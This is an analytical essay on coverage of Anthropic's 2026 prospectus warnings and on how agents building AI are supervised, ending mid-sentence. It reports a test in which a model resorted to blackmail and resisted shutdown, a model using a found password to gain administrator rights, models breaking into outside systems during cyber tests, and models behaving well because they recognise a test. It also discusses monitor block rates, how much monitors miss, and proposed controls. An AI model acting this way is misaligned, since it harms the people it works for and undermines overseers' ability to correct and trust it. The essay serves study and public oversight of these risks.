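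Outlets that reprinted the story gave it different headlines. Netscape kept AP's full headline, which ends with "outside research group says". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) replaced those words with "reportedly", which makes a published study by a named organization sound like a rumor. The Altoona Mirror, a local paper in Pennsylvania, filed the story under local business. The headline of its *Research group* (2026) continues "Anthropic AI development growing". This keeps the attribution but doesn't make clear that METR's finding was about speed, because "growing" could just as well mean that the company was hiring.

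All three carry the same piece of reporting about one study, though someone who came across them all might have taken them for separate confirmations. They also do not confirm the amendment, because METR based its estimate on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff.

The Straits Times of Singapore probably did not get its story on the amendment from AP. Its report has a Washington dateline and opens with the surge in revenue and the spending commitments, while AP's has a San Francisco dateline and contrasts the revenue with the net loss in its first sentence. The Straits Times credits Reuters for the photograph, but that does not establish who wrote the text.

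The two most similar reports of the amendment are from China, in Yicai and DoNews. They translate the name of Anthropic's policy differently but render its definition of dramatic acceleration in exactly the same Chinese words. Both then say, in nearly the same terms, that the company had not found any current model to be over the threshold and was still assessing the data. Yicai published a little under three hours earlier and labels its article original. DoNews may have drawn on that article, or both may have used the same translation of the filing. DoNews must also have used another source, because its passage on human supervision does not appear in Yicai.

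The agencies therefore seem to have done little to spread the warning of 2 November. AP distributed the accounts and then METR's study. The outlets that quoted or closely paraphrased the warning appear to have taken it from the filing, directly or through a translation, since Rijo links to the document and 吕 cites the page.

### Country, kind of outlet or source

A few articles cannot represent a nation's press, and France and Singapore are each represented by a single report of the amendment. The Chinese reports do show how much coverage can vary within one country on one day. On 3 November a Chinese reader could have read that Anthropic had slipped into a loss, that it might soon reach a threshold in its own policy, or that AI had already crossed a red line. The differences between countries in this comparison are no larger than that, and Yicai's report is much closer to Fortune's than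 to Xinzhiyuan's.

The kind of outlet better explains what each story led with. AP's business story, Fortune, The Straits Times' business section and Yicai all led with the accounts. The technology outlets Clubic, DoNews and Xinzhiyuan led with the warning. This is roughly what their readers would want. PPC Land fits less neatly, since Rijo led with the loss and quoted the warning almost immediately after. But the kind of outlet does not predict accuracy, since DoNews passed all four tests and Xinzhiyuan's headline failed the most basic one.

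Timing may also have played a part. PPC Land and Yicai published more than nine hours after AP, DoNews about 12 hours after, and Clubic almost 18. Reporters know to look for revenue and losses, which are easy to find in a filing. A changed sentence among some 90 pages of risk factors takes longer to find, and a reporter has to compare it with the October version to know that it is new. Later writers had time to make that comparison. Zinner quoted "may imminently meet" in a newsletter the following weekend, in an article on whether AI had begun to compound Anthropic's research.

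The Chinese news site Huxiu compared the 2 and 10 November versions of the prospectus line by line. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* ("Anthropic's latest prospectus changed in ten places and reads more like a horror novel"), found that the company had replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in much of the text. A presidential order of 29 September had told American federal agencies to make the same change, though it did not directly bind Anthropic. The replacement was incomplete, so a search of the later version for a phrase from the earlier one may miss it. The detail 梁 called most chilling was an incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator rights.

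The best evidence of how source documents affected coverage comes from outlets that covered Anthropic more than once. In September, when Reuters was reporting on the risk pages of the draft prospectus, The Straits Times led with "existential risks to humanity". In November it led with revenue, in the same section. AP moved the other way within three days, from a story about the accounts that didn't mention acceleration to one that opened with it. Each outlet's country and audience stayed the same between stories, but its reporters were working from a different document. Most of the new material in the amendment was financial.

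## The claim that the company admits its product could end humanity

The bluntest version of Anthropic's warnings is an online phrase with no known author, "company admits its product could end humanity". Searches in English found no article or post with those exact words, before or after 2 November. The phrase may have started on social media, where old posts are hard to search, or several people may have come up with it independently.

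Two opinion pieces from late November come close to this claim. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026), in the British magazine The New World, has a headline about "good guys" who "could kill us all". According to the summary beneath it, the share sale and the "breakneck pace" of the technology bring an AI apocalypse closer. This is d'Ancona's own accusation, not an admission by the company. Five days later, the pseudonymous newsletter writer I Am Dark Ink (2026), in *It's So Powerful, It Will Kill You*, imagined an Anthropic engineer called Bob who plays foosball at work and chats about how his job could end the world. The piece shows that the idea was circulating, but it is satire and not a reliable source on what Anthropic filed.

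The closest thing to a correction appeared on a small blog more than a month before the amendment. The summary of WPS News' *Anthropic Tells Investors Its AI Could Threaten Humanity* (2026) points out that the disclosure "still does not provide measurable evidence that human extinction is likely". That is a fair point about probability, but the phrase "its AI" in the headline is one of the errors in the simplified claim.

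### The Reuters report of 28 September

The line most likely comes from the Reuters story about the draft prospectus. The Straits Times printed a version that began with Anthropic's plan to warn investors that "advanced AI" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Three paragraphs later, Reuters wrote that few companies, if any, had issued warnings suggesting that "their technology" could cause "potential human extinction".

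The second passage is Reuters' own comment. It changes the first passage's "advanced AI" to the company's technology, and "existential risks" to extinction. Anyone summarizing the story from the second passage would have found nearly all of the simplified claim there, except the word "admits".

Reuters also mentioned that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was his personal estimate, but a hurried reader could easily have mistaken it for a figure from the prospectus.

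Some of the wording is older than the Reuters story. The American magazine Current Affairs had already published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which argued against leaving AI to private companies. On 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote on social media that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. Semafor then wrote a mock risk factor for the AI companies that offered no guarantee that "the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". "Admit", "product" and the end of humanity were thus already in use when Reuters saw the draft, and the simplification may come as much from this argument as from anything Anthropic filed.

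### The sentence in the S-1

The public filing of 26 October contains similar language, and ABC News quoted the main sentence in full. In it, Anthropic says concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. Their concern is that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run them without suitable safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic adds that the danger is greatest if someone misuses, copies or weaponizes such systems, or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy.

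The grammatical subject of the sentence is "concerns", and the subject of the clause about danger is "sufficiently advanced AI systems". Neither is Anthropic or Claude. The company is reporting a worry, which some of its people share, about a class of systems that it does not define and that other companies could also build.

A second sentence in the filing has the same structure. Tangermann (2026) quotes it in *Anthropic Appears to Be the First Company to Go Public by Warning*, an article for the technology site Futurism. In this sentence, "a wide range of stakeholders" has raised the concerns, and the risks are to "society" instead of humanity. Anthropic then says it cannot promise that its own efforts will succeed, or "that the broader AI industry will adopt similar safeguards". The last point would make little sense if the danger came only from Claude.

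### From "existential risks" to "end humanity"

Many outlets kept the wording they were given. The Straits Times and South Africa's Daily Maverick used Reuters' headline, which included "may" and put "existential risks" in quotation marks. The Russian technology site 3DNews also kept "existential risks". In Ireland, *Advanced AI could pose 'catastrophic or existential risks to humanity', Anthropic warns* (Milmo, 2026) kept the adjective "advanced" too. A day later, the Android Authority article *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (Keverenge, 2026) mentioned Claude in its headline only to identify the company.

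The technology site TechSpot went much further on 29 September, within a day of the Reuters report. Its headline, *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026), nearly matches the simplified claim, with "warns" in place of "admits" and "AI" in place of "product". In the article, TechSpot does refer to products, expressing surprise that a company would warn that "its products could bring about the end of humanity". The article's first sentence is more careful, referring to the company's most advanced models and quoting the phrase about existential risks.

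The public filing brought a second round of headlines in October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), in Fortune, put extinction alongside the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), in Axios, had a restrained headline but began with "the chance its own technology could put humanity at risk". ABC News put "its products" in the line under its headline, above an article that quotes Anthropic's actual sentence. It also put "existential risk to humanity" in quotation marks, although the filing has "risks".

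Tangermann's headline presents the company itself as the danger by saying that "it" may destroy humankind. The article calls the warning "a bizarre admission" about the risks of Anthropic's "own products". Published six days before the amendment, it is the earliest of these reports to combine the admission, the product and the destruction of humanity. By contrast, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026), published the same day as Tangermann's article and reprinted by the Deccan Chronicle in India, kept the warning's exact phrase.

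The French programmers' site Developpez.com added consciousness to the claim. According to the headline of *Le dossier d'introduction en bourse d'Anthropic* ("Anthropic's IPO filing"), the company's AI could blackmail people, or acquire a consciousness of its own and annihilate humanity. But the site's own summary treats consciousness and annihilation as separate risks. It describes the possible recognition of machine sentience as a cultural and regulatory challenge, and lists uncontrollable superintelligence among the existential dangers.

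| Report | Date | What is dangerous | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times (Reuters) | 29 September | "AI" | "Existential risks to humanity" |
| Milmo | 29 September | "Advanced AI" | "Catastrophic or existential risks" |
| TechSpot | 29 September | "Its AI" | "End humanity" |
| Keverenge | 30 September | "Advanced AI" | A "catastrophic" threat |
| Nolan | 26 October | Not named in the headline | "Human extinction" |
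| ABC News | 27 October | "Its products" (line under the headline) | "Existential risk to humanity" |
| Tangermann | 27 October | The company | "Destroy humankind" |
| Bloomberg | 27 October | Not named in the headline | "Catastrophic or existential risks" |

Each editor chose the wording separately, often working from the same sentence. TechSpot had the strong version on the first day and Bloomberg had the careful one a month later, so the wording did not get steadily worse as it passed from one outlet to the next.

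### What readers remember

Several of these articles correct their headlines further down, so it matters whether readers take in the correction. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014). They had people read four articles, two factual and two opinion pieces, and varied the headlines while keeping the text the same. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the past decade. Some readers saw a headline about the rise, and others saw one about the decline.

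Readers were better at remembering the trend that their headline emphasized. Their conclusions about burglary stayed sound, perhaps because the headline so plainly contradicted the main point that they noticed and corrected for it. The results for the opinion pieces were more worrying. One piece set an expert's assurances about genetically modified food against a layperson's fears, and people who read it under an alarming headline expected more harm to public health than its evidence justified.

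The ABC News article is structured similarly, with "its products" at the top and "sufficiently advanced AI systems" several paragraphs later. If the effect carries over, many readers would remember the warning as being about Claude, even after reading the sentence that contradicts that. But everyone in the experiment had an article to read, while someone who sees only "company admits its product could end humanity" in a social media feed doesn't see any correction.

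### The line word by word

Companies have to disclose serious dangers in a prospectus, and Anthropic had been discussing this one openly for a long time, so "admits" wrongly suggests that it had been hiding or denying the danger. In January it published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (Padmanabhan, 2026) quotes the company's description of AI as possibly among the most "potentially dangerous technologies in human history" and its statement that "we are developing this very technology ourselves". Four days later, Amodei published a 38-page essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

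Anthropic even touched on the subject in a July commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026) covered in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. In September, employees stated the danger in public, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported it in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, almost three weeks before Reuters reported on the draft. Keverenge used a better verb than "admits," writing that the warning "formalizes" concerns that the company's researchers and others had already raised.

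"Its product" is the least accurate part of the claim. Readers will probably think of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The sentence in the S-1 is about AI systems above some level of capability, whoever makes them, and Anthropic does not say that any current model has reached that level. Reuters, reporting on the draft, gave the same subject, "advanced AI".

Elsewhere in the draft, Anthropic did describe dangers from its own models, which were real but smaller than the end of humanity. It told investors that its models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to resist being shut down and behavior "resembling blackmail". TechSpot explained that the blackmail came from a simulated test that combined a threat of shutdown with conflicting goals, in which the older model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96% of the time. Anthropic had designed the scenario, which involved a fictional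 executive, to force a choice between harmful behavior and accepting replacement or failure. It said that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmailed anyone in those tests.

Anthropic did say "could", but on the condition that people fail to build and run the systems with adequate safeguards. Leaving out that condition makes the danger seem like a fixed property of the technology, and makes safety work seem to make no difference.

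The word "could" also doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is, and the quoted passages of the filing give no estimate. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying would mean 8,000 expected deaths. A 10% chance, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, would mean 800 million. "Could" fits both cases, though the second is 100,000 times as likely. People who share the line may have very different probabilities in mind without realizing it.

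"End humanity" describes only the worst of the outcomes that Anthropic named. Anthropic wrote "catastrophic or existential", and researchers use "existential risk" for both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If a small group used AI to set up a dictatorship that could never be overthrown, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A "catastrophic" outcome can be much smaller, such as an engineered disease that killed millions but from which humanity could recover.

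TechSpot and Nolan also substituted extinction for existential risk. This is understandable, because few newspaper readers know the technical definition and extinction is the clearest example. But the substitution turns a warning about a range of disasters into a prediction of extinction.

### An older warning attached to a newer one

Linking the line to the November filing also confuses the timing. Reuters had reported the existential-risk language five weeks before the amendment, and the public could read it in the S-1 a week before. The new warning of 2 November was about the speed of Anthropic's research, and none of the reported changes raised the company's assessment of the risk of extinction.

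The older warning is about the fate of humanity if any developer builds sufficiently advanced AI, and it has no date. The newer one is about Anthropic's own work and the pace of research, and it might come true very soon. The simplified claim combines "its" from the newer warning with "end humanity" from the older one. In a November news feed, it also carries the urgency of "imminently", a word Anthropic never applied to a catastrophe.

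The warnings are connected, because faster AI research gives people more reason to worry about the older one. Mills quotes Anthropic's October statement that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. If AI research speeds up and safety research does not keep pace, the company is more likely to end up with a powerful system that lacks adequate safeguards, which is the condition in the existential-risk sentence.

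But this argument has several steps, and each could fail. AI might speed up safety research too, or a developer might hold back a model until its safeguards were ready. Even a powerful system without adequate safeguards might cause serious damage far short of a catastrophe. Anthropic's amendment concerns the first step, the speed of the research, but the simplified version includes only the last step, the catastrophe itself.

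### The best case for the line

The line is a simplification, but it conveys the gravity of the subject better than coverage that discusses only revenue and spending commitments. Anthropic named existential risks to humanity in a document meant to sell its shares. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes.

Cautious legal wording can also obscure how serious a statement is. By writing "concerns have been raised", a company can mention the end of humanity without saying whether it shares those concerns. But Anthropic said that some of them came from "within our organization", and its chief executive has written at length about the same dangers, so it would be odd to insist that the company was only passing on other people's fears.

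The strongest evidence for the claim comes from Anthropic's own statements in the filing. The sentence on existential risk is reassuring only because it says the danger arises without proper safeguards. But ABC News also quotes Anthropic's concession that its own safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. In another passage, the company says that its most capable current models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models also broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although the company found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own.

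Together, these passages support the serious claim that Anthropic sells products with some dangerous abilities and imperfect protections, and is trying to build much more capable systems of a kind that some of its own staff believe could threaten humanity. That claim combines three separate parts of the filing, and even so it is not an admission that Claude could end humanity. An accurate headline could be almost as short as the simplification, and Reuters had already written one on 28 September.

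## Shelly Palmer's question of who supervises AI that builds AI

Two days after Anthropic filed the amendment, Shelly Palmer published a column about one word in it. Palmer is a professor of advanced media at Syracuse University and runs a firm that advises companies on AI. Most of the press covered Anthropic's finances or the speed of its research, but Palmer asked who would supervise that research and what the supervision would consist of.

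Palmer starts from the fact that each generation of Claude helps build the next. Anthropic relies on "meaningful" human supervision, but Palmer objects that a person can approve a decision without understanding it, and concludes that "meaningful" needs a better definition. He also predicts that AI will eventually go beyond what people can understand, and illustrates the gap by comparing an IQ of 160 with one of 1,600.

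The point about approval and the prediction are easy to run together, but the first could be right even if the second is wrong.

### Approving without understanding

People approved things they did not understand long before AI. In 2010, several large American lenders suspended foreclosures after employees testified that they had signed sworn statements without checking the facts in them. One employee of the lender GMAC had signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute over eight-hour days. There were too many documents to check, though they were not hard to understand, and the lender needed only the signature.

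An engineer at an AI company could end up in the same position with today's models. If agents propose hundreds of changes to a training program in a day, the engineer can approve each one and still be unable to explain what the new program does. Palmer's complaint about the word "meaningful" is therefore sound even if AI is not superhuman.

Palmer's test is probably too strict if it requires every approver to understand every decision. Chief executives routinely approve chip designs they can't read, and nobody thinks this reckless, because they rely on engineers who understand the designs and would answer for a mistake. When AI does most of the work, though, there may be nobody at the company who understands it. A better test would be whether some person understands the decision and whether the approver has good reason to rely on that person.

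### The IQ comparison

The comparison of 160 with 1,600 does not work as a measurement because IQ ranks people against one another. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 160 is four standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 30,000 reaches it. If scores followed the same curve all the way up, the highest scorer among 8 billion people would have an IQ of roughly 195. A score of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above the average, and the odds against it would have more than 2,000 digits, so it does not correspond to any rank among people.

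IQ also has no true zero, so a score of 1,600 would not mean ten times the intelligence of a score of 160, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

Palmer may have meant only that the gap will be very large, but the number implies that people and machines can be measured on a single scale. Current models don't fit such a scale well. In its June essay, Anthropic described Claude as much better at carrying out research than at deciding which research is worth doing.

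Without the number, the prediction is that AI systems will produce research that no person can follow, even with time and help, which is plausible. How much this matters depends on whether people can check work they cannot follow, and often they can. If a computer finds the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without knowing how the computer found them. Chess programs play moves that baffle grandmasters, but the grandmasters can see that the programs win. Some AI research can be checked in the same way. If Claude invents a training method that nobody understands, Anthropic can train a small model with it and see whether the scores go up.

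But a score helps much less in deciding whether a new model is safe. A model might behave well in a test because it has the values its developer wanted, or because it has recognized the test. To tell which, people need to understand something about the model itself or how it was developed. This narrows Palmer's prediction to the worry that people may still be able to confirm that a successor is more capable when they can no longer confirm that it is safe.

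### What Anthropic measured in September

Anthropic had answered part of Palmer's question almost seven weeks before he asked it. On 17 September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as wanting to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

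For the first measurement, Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. AI "collaborates" at AL3 and "leads" at AL4. In *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* ("Claude already 'leads' 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D"), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 杨宸 writes that "leads" means people give high-level instructions and supervise while AI does most of the work.

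In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% of the work, and at AL5 on none of it. By Anthropic's account, a person therefore still supervised all the work it measured. But for about a quarter of the work, the person mostly supervised, and Palmer's distinction between approving and understanding matters most there.

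*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26%. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how the staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

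An AI judged how much of the work AI was doing. This may be the only practical way to repeat the exercise every month, but a judge that misreads one kind of task will probably misread it every time, and a second copy of the same model may well make the same mistake. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* ("Anthropic publishes three indicators of the pace of its internal AI development"), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, says that to verify the figure, outsiders would need a method that all developers share, and either a third party or another company's model to check the judge.

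The third measurement is the share of computing power that goes to safety. In one week of July, Anthropic devoted to safety 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, and 12% of the part used for AI-led research. IT之家 notes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share of computing power does not show that safety gets a small share of the effort.

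### Machines that watch machines

The figures on oversight are the most relevant to Palmer's column. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the platform that Anthropic's staff use most. An agent can also hand dozens of tasks to agents of its own, as Wheatley explains, so the person who gave the original instruction may see only the first agent's result.

No staff could watch all this directly, and Anthropic leaves most of the watching to automated monitors. According to 박, every agent action passes through monitoring. One monitor checks what an agent is about to do and can block or change a dangerous action. Agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or at least 21,000.

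杨宸 warns against reading the 0.002% as the rate at which Claude misbehaves, because the figure counts only the actions the monitor stopped, not those it missed. Suppose all 21,000 blocks were correct. If the monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions, it missed about 2,300 in August, and if it catches half, it missed 21,000. Anthropic would report the same coverage and blocking rate in both cases.

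The other monitor reviews what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for closer inspection, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000.

People can read fifty a week with care, so these reviews may well be meaningful in Palmer's sense. But they see only what the machines rank highest. Anthropic could have people read more. Reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours a week, or more than 400 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive but not impossible for a company of Anthropic's size, and reviewers would still have a milder form of the GMAC employee's problem.

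Human oversight extends beyond these 50 transcripts, since researchers also direct their own agents, read the results and review code. But their attention is already scarce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person to respond. Every check by a person now visibly slows the work, and a company in a close race has an obvious reason to make the checks shorter or less frequent.

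Anthropic's executives and board oversee the staff, and an independent trust selects most of the board's members. The board can replace the chief executive or refuse to fund a project, and directors who do not owe their seats to ordinary shareholders may find it easier to choose safety over revenue. But directors depend on what the staff report to them, so they won't understand what the agents have built if the staff don't.

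### What outsiders can see

Outside reviewers could help with this supervision if they see enough information. METR, the nonprofit that later assessed the speed of Anthropic's research, has reviewed the company's risk reports several times this year, and the terms of those reviews have improved.

In May, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic had written about automated research in its February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This useful criticism shows that a reviewer can find weaknesses in an argument without watching the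 research.

The terms were still restrictive in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic neither used the veto nor removed anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, they were reviewing what Anthropic had written about its models. Amodei had conceded the general problem with such reports in September, in a sentence that Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

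METR had much better access for the work it published on 5 November. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, including one that favored the company. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low.

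The public therefore has to take METR's word for much of this, and METR acknowledges that a lot of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way. Relying on METR is better than relying on Anthropic, but for now only a handful of people outside the company can judge for themselves how well it supervises its AI.

Anthropic has promised to go further by placing evaluators from several organizations inside the company. They are to have access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the 26%.

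### Amodei's measures of 30 November

The plan for embedded evaluators is part of a larger program that Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, almost four weeks after Palmer's column. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with these evaluators. He also proposes federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI as a whole.

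The speed limit comes closest to Palmer's question. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. He calls this "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

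This wording lets Anthropic use the new model for safety research from the first day and keep using the previous model for capabilities research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). It found that waiting 60 days each time would delay ASI by about four months, and waiting 14 days by 37 days. The effect is small because the model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

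Estimates like these depend heavily on the forecasting model, so the exact number of days should not be taken too seriously. The reasoning behind them is harder to dismiss, since a developer that waits gives up only the improvement of its newest model over its second newest.

Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) separates such steps from the laws Amodei is asking for. The table separates the main forms of supervision in the same way.

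| Measure | In place in early December 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of agents | Yes, at Anthropic | Independent tests of how much the monitors miss |
| Human review of flagged transcripts | About 50 a week in August | – |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Begun at Anthropic | A legal requirement for frontier developers |
| Wait before a new model does capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days, by law |
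| Delay to pretraining | At least six weeks, for one model | Pacing of the whole frontier |
| Limits on capability tied to progress in monitoring | No | Common limits that each lab would adopt |

Everything in the middle column is voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it. Amodei's proposals would change that, but only if Congress acted on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei arguing that a company should also remain liable for harm it causes through a lack of reasonable care, even if it has complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own. A lawsuit comes after the damage, so it would help little if the damage is a loss of control.

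Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when he ought to stop the car. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

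For Palmer's question, the condition for ending the wait matters more than its length. Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days, whether or not anyone understands the new model by then. Reviewers get more time, which they badly need, but nobody has to show that the reviewers learned anything.

### Can reviewers judge the work?

More time and access would help only if reviewers can tell good research from bad, and there is little public data on how often they miss mistakes that AI introduces. METR's experience in November is a reason for caution, because its researchers had much better access than before and were still significantly uncertain about how to put the evidence together. Anthropic's own researchers were too.

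METR was judging the pace of a whole company's research, which is harder than judging a single experiment that comes with results. But a result can look sound and still depend on a mistake that a hurried reviewer would miss.

Having AI do more of the reviewing would not resolve Palmer's question. Monitors may be good at noticing when an agent deletes files it should not touch, but deciding whether a line of research is sound requires different judgment. Anthropic's figures on coverage and blocking do not show that its monitors have that judgment.

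Supervision may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming more difficult to monitor.

Human supervision is still useful, because a reviewer who misses some mistakes will catch others, and several reviewers with different blind spots will catch more. But until someone measures how much reviewers miss, a signature from a qualified person is weak evidence that the work is sound, which is close to Palmer's point.

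### What a checkable definition could require

Palmer is right that "meaningful" needs a better definition, and parts of one already exist. The most useful part is in 박's list of what outside verification would require. For the oversight of agents, developers would have to publish how often their monitors detect known kinds of misbehavior, and an independent team would have to try to get past those monitors. This would provide information that the 100% coverage figure leaves out.

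The same kind of test would work on people. A developer could plant 100 known faults among the changes that agents propose, send them through the usual review, and publish how many the reviewers caught. If the reviewers approved 40 of the 100, their approval would mean little. The test would measure understanding indirectly, since a reviewer who understands a change is more likely to notice what is wrong with it. It would also show whether reviewers were getting worse as the volume of work grew.

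A definition should also settle what happens when supervision falls short. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a November proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that could do this. Labs would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Unlike the 14-day wait, such a limit would hold until the lab reached that milestone.

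Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. That later stage teaches the model to write code and solve problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea and published the company's own figures in reply, but he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One weakness is that two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they learn afterward, including how well they do AI research. The share of research that AI leads might be a useful second measure, if someone outside the company could verify it.

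The milestones are the harder part. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but a lab that wants to release its next model has an interest in judging its oversight good enough, so someone else would have to decide whether it had reached the milestone. Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates, provided they can run the tests themselves and publish results the company dislikes. METR's terms in November already allowed it to disagree publicly with Anthropic about the July models, but not to show most of its evidence.

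## The dispute over whether to believe the warning

Commentators were arguing about whether to trust Anthropic's warnings months before the company amended its prospectus. Some took the warnings at face value, while others called them advertising or lobbying. Still others found them too mild, or thought the company condemned itself by issuing them. Most of these writers were judging the June essay, the earlier versions of the prospectus or the share sale. Only Ajeya Cotra of METR was responding directly to the sentence of 2 November.

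### A sincere warning, and perhaps a late one

More than four months before the amendment, Goldstein (2026) judged the company "absolutely right to issue a warning". *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is about the June essay. He takes Anthropic at its word and thinks it is committed to organizing a collective response, but he also thinks it understated the risks. He goes much further than the company in predicting that self-improving AI will cut the time between innovations from months "to literally seconds". That is hard to believe, because a developer still has to train each new model on real computers.

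In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. If so, Anthropic's wording, "may imminently meet", was too cautious. She wrote on 6 November, four days after the amendment and one day after METR published its study of Anthropic. Cotra did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, and she writes that her opinions are her own. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it met the threshold, but it relied on what it expected from future models, while Cotra relied on METR's account of progress so far.

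Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple version of the arithmetic, which may differ from hers, shows how that could happen. Suppose the pace of progress took a year to double. Research now goes twice as fast, so the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. However many doublings follow, together they take less than

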